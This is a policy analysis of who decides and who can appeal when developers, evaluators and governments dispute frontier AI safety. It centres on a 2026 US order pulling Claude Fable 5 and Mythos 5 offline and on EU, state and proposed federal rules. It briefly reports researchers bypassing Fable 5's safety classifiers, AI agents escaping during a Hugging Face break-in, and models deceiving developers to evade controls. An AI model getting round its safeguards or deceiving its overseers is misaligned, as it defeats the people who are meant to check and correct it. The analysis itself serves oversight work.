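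The developers also choose their reviewers. Suppose five equally competent evaluators differ in how much evidence they demand. A company that picks the least demanding one can publish a favourable review every time without anyone behaving dishonestly. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this with METR, which has been a fairly demanding critic, but the next company might. Having a public body assign the evaluator would be safer. Evaluating several companies in a common exercise would also help, because a company that stayed out would be conspicuous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

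Reviewers are also short of time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A reviewer in that position can probably find a flawed survey but could easily miss a flaw somewhere in the logs.

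These reviews give the developer ample notice and opportunity to be heard, since Anthropic sees every objection in draft and can answer it. The people who bear the risk have no comparable role. A hospital, for example, cannot submit a question to METR's team or appeal a conclusion it thinks is too lenient.

The reviews are also largely voluntary. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive external review. Anthropic has since proposed making such reviews compulsory.

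The most important limitation is that evaluators' findings do not bind developers. When METR found the evidence inadequate in May, Anthropic had no duty to restrict Opus 4.6 or run a better survey. When METR thought in November that models might have crossed a threshold, McCandlish replied that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to its policy. A developer could give such findings more weight while keeping the final decision. It could commit in advance to hold a model at its current level of access whenever a reviewer finds the evidence inadequate, until it supplies better evidence or its board publicly explains why it is going ahead.

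## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An independent evaluator can publish its doubts about a model but cannot take it off the market. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline, but it had no established procedure for telling the company what was wrong with its safety argument or for hearing the company's response.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* claimed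 that these safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market, but the government rejected that claim.

### From release to restoration

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | The president signs an order creating a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
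| June 12 | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 p.m.; both models are offline by about 10 p.m. |
| June 14 | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| June 26 | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

In a letter quoted by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying the models to any other country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick did not explicitly order the company to withdraw the models, but it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. This seems to have been the intention. According to a US official in Axios' *How the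 world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to come down, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The first talks had reached an impasse by June 16, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate for a partial release but reserved the right to change his mind. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that four days later he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

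### Conflicting accounts

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official calls the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic responds that nobody begged or asked, and that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. The dispute is about phone calls made before the letter, so it can't be settled by reading the letter. If the first call came at 1 p.m., as an Anthropic source told Axios, the company had a little over four hours before the letter arrived.

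Anthropic and officials also disagree about whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while officials complain that the company failed to "honor" the June 2 order. The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes a clause in the order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and notes that the voluntary scheme was not yet running. So the order did not require Anthropic to get approval, whatever officials had told the company.

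Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. According to a Reuters story in Dawn, Lutnick did name the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. These accounts are compatible, since he named a kind of misuse without presenting evidence for it.

The basis for the decision is less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5. Amazon's finding may have triggered a decision that officials were already considering for other reasons. If so, Anthropic spent much of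 June answering only part of the officials' objection.

### What the bypass showed

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. She considered the model's help ordinary defensive work, which developers could not block without making the model worse at repairing software.

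In its first statement, Anthropic described the flaws as minor. It later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Almost all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose. The government says it ran its own tests, but it has not published them. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the NSA believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. That would be far more serious than anything in Moussouris's account. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency found more than Amazon did or only interpreted the same finding differently.

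### The arguments, and where they conflicted

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour and not the model's full range of hacking skills. It also argued that attackers gained nothing new, because other public models could do the same things. It said that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so a rule that a single one justified recalling a model would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

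The administration never published its full argument, but officials' remarks suggest how it went. Anthropic had itself warned that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so the public's protection depended on Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had got past them, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had also called officials. A successful bypass shows that a gap exists, but not how much a more determined attacker could get through it. Officials also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness", because it had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. They already had doubts about its judgement, since it had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. (Anthropic says it cut off that company promptly when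 asked.)

The dispute was partly about facts. Anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could have checked within days what Fable 5 had produced and whether weaker models could match it.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what could be inferred from the report. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good undercutting objection to the government's use of the report, because a result that eight weaker models can reproduce is poor evidence of a special danger from Fable 5. But the comparison does not show that the bypass would fail on harder tasks, where Fable 5 might do much more than the weaker models could. Testers could have tried the bypass on those tasks, and a published result would have been more useful than either side's statements.

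The parties also disagreed about acceptable risk. Anthropic's warning about halting all releases holds only if the government would apply the same rule to every model. An official told Axios that other models fell below the bar Mythos had set, so the rule might have covered only the most capable ones. That would be a defensible policy, but officials did not write it down, and their side had been inconsistent about where the bar was. According to Hyperdimensional, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who defended the June controls, had earlier praised the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and argued that it was about as capable as Mythos.

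The settlement did not specify an acceptable level of risk. As in the Larkfield example, a persistent attacker could eventually get past even a classifier that stops 99 percent of attempts. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that could reproduce the exploit. The government evidently accepted some remaining doubt, but the only public explanation Fortune (2026) reports is Lutnick's, that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

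### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China, but never one this broad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

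The second power fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered the whole world. A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

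Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's probable reply that access to a model might amount to releasing the technology. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this reply unconvincing because Commerce has previously held that merely potential access is not a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic. He calls the legal framework plausible and thinks answers useful for building cyberweapons could themselves count as controlled technology. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

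In a letter published on June 18, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler did not fully answer this question in his later testimony. He said that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications get, but that sign-off is separate from the process the members asked about.

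Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Was speed or secrecy justified?

The case for acting fast is strong if officials believed that the safeguards could be removed. Criminals can do serious damage in hours. A foreign laboratory could also collect the model's answers during a delay and use them to copy it, a worry that Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports. No later order could recover those answers. Because the weights were still on servers Anthropic controlled, switching off access would stop further misuse almost at once, and the government could restore access if it was wrong. Waiting for Anthropic to agree meant relying on a company that loses money when it withdraws a product.

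There are also good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the bypass would have taught it to attackers before Anthropic could fix it. Explaining how China might use the models could have exposed intelligence sources, and announcing that the models would soon be unavailable would have encouraged people to extract what they could first. Even thezvi, who doubts the government's technical claims, warns in *The Once And Future Fable #2* against assuming that Anthropic will be right next time.

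Frazier (2026) objects in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that people should know the rules in advance, and that officials need clear authority and should treat similar cases alike. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restricting foreign access shuts out allied governments' safety institutes, which weakens the shared evidence about dangerous models. Five senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real, but warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. In their August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they asked for standards for emergency action, a chance for companies to present technical evidence, and a way to appeal.

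The arguments for speed and secrecy justify ordering the models offline before a full hearing and keeping the technique from the public. They do much less to justify withholding the reasons from Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report. If the NSA's analysis was classified, Anthropic employees with security clearances could have read it. Chatham House notes that the company's engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos, so some of them presumably have clearances. The need for speed also mostly ended at 10 p.m. on June 12, and officials then had 18 days to write down what Anthropic had to prove.

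### The fairness checklist

| Criterion | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | A few hours' warning by phone, then a letter that named a risk but gave no evidence |
| Right to be heard | Calls before the order and technical meetings within days |
| Access to evidence | Anthropic had Amazon's report, but at first only verbal evidence from the government |
| Impartial decider | Lutnick called Anthropic at the president's direction, while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court |
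| Equal resources | Anthropic could send senior engineers to Washington, but a small developer might not manage this |
| Standing for outsiders | Users and allies had no formal role in the talks, though one customer sued |
| Protection of secrets | Good for the technique, but officials kept their reasons private too |
| Speed | Very fast to impose, but 18 days to lift |
| Appeal | Anthropic could negotiate with the same officials or go to court |
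| Accuracy | Unknown, because the government's tests are unpublished |

Anthropic had more opportunity to be heard than the criticism suggests. Under the reasoning in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the government can issue an urgent order before a hearing if one follows promptly, and the company was meeting officials within two days. But those officials belonged to the administration that had imposed the controls, and the meetings were closer to bargaining than to a hearing. By the end, Anthropic had promised the government early access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. Much of this may be good policy, but the promises went well beyond fixing one bypass. The senators asked what legal authority the government had for changes it demanded informally under threat of controls.

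Officials insist that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated to the decision. No document proves otherwise, and OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, which suggests that the administration was not concerned only with Anthropic. Still, the officials' assurance would be much easier to believe if someone independent had made the decision.

Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, this counts against the order, although those researchers may not have seen everything the NSA had. The dispute shows that the government can remove a model worldwide in an evening without first giving its developer a reasoned written case, but one case can't establish how often such orders would be mistaken or whether a neutral panel would have decided differently. Fable 5's first three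 days without a known disaster are also weak evidence that the model was safe.

Anthropic has since proposed a common severity scale for bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Had the scale existed in June, it could have separated the testable questions from the decision about how severe was too severe. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on capability gained, at least on Anthropic's evidence. But the proposal does not settle who assigns the scores when a developer and a government disagree.

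## Rights of challenge in AI law and in current proposals

A law can set in advance who decides when a developer and a government disagree, and how the losing side can challenge the decision. The European Union has such a law for the most capable models. California and New York instead require disclosure, and neither requires developers to get approval before a release. Congress is considering several bills that would go further, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a proposal.

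### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the final decision, subject to review by the EU's courts. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't explicitly require a safety case, but a developer that doesn't follow the code of practice has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which would be hard to do without something similar.

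A developer can first contest whether these duties apply. The Act presumes that they do if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but it must prove this, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, and every six months after that, but only for reasons that have arisen since the last decision. If Larkfield thinks the Commission misread its original evidence, it must go to court.

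Outsiders can raise concerns in two ways. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind it, much as a well-recorded defeater does. Under Article 89, companies that build their own AI systems on a model can lodge a reasoned complaint against its developer. A hospital that had built a scheduling assistant on Larkfield's model could probably use this right, but one that only feared an attack by someone else using the model could not, although it might have far more to lose. The second hospital could send its evidence to a panel member and hope for an alert, but the AI Office may decide not to act on it.

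If the Commission does act, its powers increase in steps.

| Article | What the Commission can do | How the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Answer, perhaps after a structured dialogue |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can extend to source code | Explain its tests and safeguards, perhaps in a structured dialogue |
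| 93 | Request compliance, better safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Offer commitments in a structured dialogue, which the Commission can make binding |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Reply to the Commission's preliminary findings |

The structured dialogues are optional, and only the AI Office can start one. If Larkfield offers to improve its monitoring, the Commission can accept the offer and close the matter. Article 93 gives the hospital no chance to object that the improved monitoring would still miss attacks in Portuguese.

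The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can request better safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat that condition, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for better safeguards, because EU law generally demands proportionality, but a developer would reasonably prefer an explicit requirement.

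Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in a 2019 regulation on product safety enforcement. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how to challenge the measure, and give the developer at least ten working days to reply before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. These protections closely match what the *Mathews* factors suggested for an urgent withdrawal, and they are much stronger than those Anthropic received in June 2026. The Act leaves further details to implementing rules, including how the Commission chooses outside experts and what safeguards apply before a fine.

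A developer normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On technical questions, it mostly checks whether the Commission applied the law correctly, followed the procedure and avoided obvious errors. Larkfield could therefore win by showing that the Commission ignored its retest in twenty languages, but probably not by showing that another expert would have read the results more favourably. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Anyone else challenging a decision has to show that it concerns them directly and individually, so a hospital in the same position as every other hospital would almost certainly fail.

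The Act is stronger than American law in giving a public body access to the model and the power to withdraw it. But the model can stay on the market while the Commission investigates, so delay favours the developer unless the Commission uses its emergency powers.

### State laws and California's suit against OpenAI

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American state laws on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. These laws do not require an official to judge whether a framework is good enough before a release.

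Adequacy can still come up indirectly. California forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about compliance with their own frameworks, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Larkfield published its claim that attackers cannot get serious help, and left out that all its testers wrote in English, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. Larkfield would answer that it honestly believed the claim and that 2,000 tests supported it. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to infer the claim from those tests, which is close to deciding whether the safety case was adequate. A cautious company could avoid such a challenge by claiming less.

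New York's law will also rely on lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Connecticut's approach is narrower, and Tam describes it as focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but a report only helps them if an official follows it up.

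On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company and the state are therefore contesting the adequacy of those safeguards in court, four months after the break-in.

A lawsuit has some advantages over the other formats. Each side has its own lawyers, both can appeal, and the state can use the court's powers to obtain documents and question employees under oath. No evaluator has had a right to that kind of access. The judge also does not depend on OpenAI for access to its next model.

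The drawbacks are that the state ordinarily has to prove its case and that suits of this kind tend to follow an accident. Suppose that one inadequate safety case in twenty leads to a visible attack, and that the state wins half of the suits that follow. A developer is then penalized for one inadequate case in forty. If skipping a proper retest saves $1 million, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to make skipping it unprofitable on average. Penalties under the state disclosure laws don't come close to that, though damages under other laws might. A judge who knows that the agents escaped may also find it hard to imagine how the safeguards looked beforehand.

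### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for a federal law dated June 2, 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, before public release. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and publish the findings and its response to them.

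Larkfield could thus read that its monitoring misses half of successful attacks in Portuguese, reply that it disagrees, and release the model the same day. The public would know about the disagreement, which is more than most people learn now. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, calls the arrangement a well-funded government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. She thinks disclosure and later liability can work for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because neither would undo the catastrophe.

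CAISI would also have a deadline. If it missed it because of limited staff, hardware or "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and to keep developers free to release improvements step by step. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

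An example with invented numbers shows how much this default can matter. Suppose CAISI receives 100 models, 10 of them unsafe, and finishes 80 percent of its evaluations in time. An evaluation catches 80 percent of unsafe models, and developers hold back every model it catches. On average, 3.6 unsafe models are released, 2 because they weren't evaluated in time and 1.6 because the evaluation missed them. If a one-month extension lets CAISI finish every evaluation, only 2 unsafe models are released, but 18 safe models are delayed by a month. In the units used earlier, where a wrongly accepted model counts as 99 units of harm and a month's delay as 0.1, the extension prevents about 158 units and causes 1.8.

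The comparison is this lopsided because it assumes that the unsafe models would do enormous harm and that one month is enough. An agency with no deadline might keep safe models waiting for a year. But a developer can also keep the agency from finishing on time, for instance by submitting three models at once or answering questions slowly. Any deadline should pause while the agency is waiting for the developer's answer.

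The blueprint also lets companies redact security information and trade secrets from their public reports. Khan points out that it names nobody to settle disputes over redactions. The yearly audit would not settle them, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the framework was adequate. She recommends giving a regulator the unredacted reports.

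### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) eight days after OpenAI's proposal and two days before the government's June order. Anthropic accepts that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator could generally publish any concerns that did not reveal confidential information.

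A government agency could seek a remedy for any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

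The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency that lawmakers could combine freely. One would require the agency to sue for every remedy instead of imposing it. In an imminent emergency, the agency could act first or ask for a fast-tracked case, and a provisional order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. Others would require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard and let developers challenge its remedies through expedited judicial review.

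These are good protections against an arbitrary order, but the second limit leaves a serious gap. None of the four violations covers a report whose evidence fails to support its conclusion. Suppose an evaluator finds Larkfield's evidence inadequate but thinks, for reasons of its own, that the risk is probably low, as METR did with Anthropic's report in May 2026. The evaluator would say so in public, but the agency could do nothing. Nor could the agency act if its own scientists found a dangerous flaw that the evaluator had missed. A fifth violation, for a report whose evidence an evaluator finds inadequate, would let the agency act in the first case and put the burden of proof back on the developer.

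The limits also make the choice of evaluator important, since a lenient one could prevent the agency from acting at all. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

A later draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and Politico published on October 16, moved away from strong powers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Within days the company promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 30, Amodei published a new outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls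 for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes risk assessments before training or internal use, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Such a wait would give critics time to object while an objection could still change the outcome, which the June framework did not.

### The bills in Congress

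*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who examines a model and what the developer must show.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeal procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarises the July version, under which the developer could seek an expedited administrative hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go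 to the federal district court in Washington and, if it lost, to the appeals court above it. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

Putting the burden of proof on the Secretary is reasonable for an order that takes effect before a hearing, but the standard matters a great deal. If the Secretary had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, a model with a 30 percent chance of causing one would go back on sale. A better rule would require the Secretary to show good reason to suspect a severe danger, and then give the developer a short time to respond.

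The July version also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage officials from looking for a more convenient law, which critics say they did in June. Officials could still try to avoid the procedure by describing the same worry as a different one, such as a foreign military's use of the model.

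Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the responsible office's duties under the bill, including licensing these organisations, setting rules for their reports and defining which changes to a model are substantial. That last definition would determine when a critic could reopen a settled dispute.

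Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Act reverses the default in OpenAI's blueprint. If the reviewers are not convinced, the model stays unreleased, just as an offshore platform stays idle if its safety case is not accepted. An understaffed office could therefore hold up safe models, including ones that would help hospitals repair their software.

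Under the SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, government evaluators from CAISI would work inside AI companies and test models before internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quotes Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, as saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release, which puts the burden on the developer. The announcement also promises due process but doesn't describe a hearing or an appeal.

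Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but they worry about its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, and most of the other provisions after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model without the standards or embedded evaluators that would help it decide whether it should. During that time, Larkfield could face another improvised order, and the hospital would have no standard to cite.

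Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system in an emergency, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. If Congress passed both this bill and the July version of FRONTIER, it would have to reconcile them, because FRONTIER allows emergency restrictions on grounds of catastrophic risk only through one procedure. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, in which case no safety case for such a system could be adequate.

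None of these bills is law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

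### The rules side by side

For the FRONTIER Act, the table shows the July procedure for emergency orders. For MONITOR and SAFE AI, the last two columns give the ordinary rules of American administrative law, which would apply unless Congress changed them.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Who bears the burden | What happens by default | Who has standing | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
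| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission for a breach; the developer for an exemption from classification | The model stays on the market | The developer; firms building on the model can complain | EU courts |
| California and New York | The developer, then a court if the state sues | The attorney general | The developer can release | The attorney general | Higher state courts |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Nobody, before release | The developer can release, even if CAISI misses its deadline | CAISI can only recommend | No block to appeal |
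| Anthropic's framework, with its proposed limits | A court | The agency | The developer can release | The agency, for four violations | Expedited judicial review |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary | The model stays available unless the Secretary acts | The developer | A hearing, then two levels of federal court |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | The developer, in effect | The model stays unreleased | The developer, or someone with a concrete injury | Federal court |
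| SAFE AI draft | The Commerce Secretary | The developer, in effect | The developer can release after testing unless the Secretary blocks it | The developer, or someone with a concrete injury | Federal court |

The default may matter more than the formal burden of proof. The same evaluator could read the same logs and have the same doubts under Anthropic's framework and the MONITOR Act, yet the results could be opposite. Under the framework, the agency would have to find a violation and win a lawsuit, whereas under MONITOR, Larkfield would have to wait.

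### Definitions that exclude objections

A critic's objection must also fit the law's definitions. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, yet the bill might not have covered such an incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The break-in started inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue about whether an attack on a real company still counts as testing, though a drafter could settle this by adding one sentence to the bill.

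The Great American AI Act, the June draft that became FRONTIER, had a different gap. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than those in the state laws because it did not require actual harm. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Anthropic's framework includes these cases if they happen outside a test designed to provoke them and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A report of such a case would be among the most useful information a regulator could receive in a dispute about misalignment.

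Definitions can also take a long time to settle. Khan's example is a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the federal government, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Starting with a rough list of examples and revising it each year would probably work better than waiting for a perfect one.

### Whose interests the proposals serve

OpenAI's blueprint would protect developers from a government veto, and from a patchwork of state rules by replacing state laws on frontier risks with one federal law. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that testing these systems takes expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. This is a good argument for federal testing but a much weaker one for removing state enforcement, because a state attorney general does not need a testing laboratory to sue over a misleading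 statement. Khan adds that Congress could remove the state laws years before the federal replacement worked. To its credit, the blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability, so it would not free the company from liability for severe harm.

Anthropic's framework would preserve state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Its limits on official discretion would protect every covered developer, but they are especially valuable to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Its requirements for risk reports and outside evaluators would also cost Anthropic less than they would cost most of its competitors, since Anthropic already has both. These two requirements could still be good policy, because they would make every developer easier to challenge.

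The bills would also benefit particular groups. Capitol Releases collected an endorsement of FRONTIER from Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, who favours a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition might make verifiers faster and cheaper, but it could also encourage developers to shop for lenient ones unless the bill included a safeguard such as the random assignment that Anthropic suggests. Licensing under MONITOR encourages caution, but it may also give an advantage to large companies that can afford a long application.

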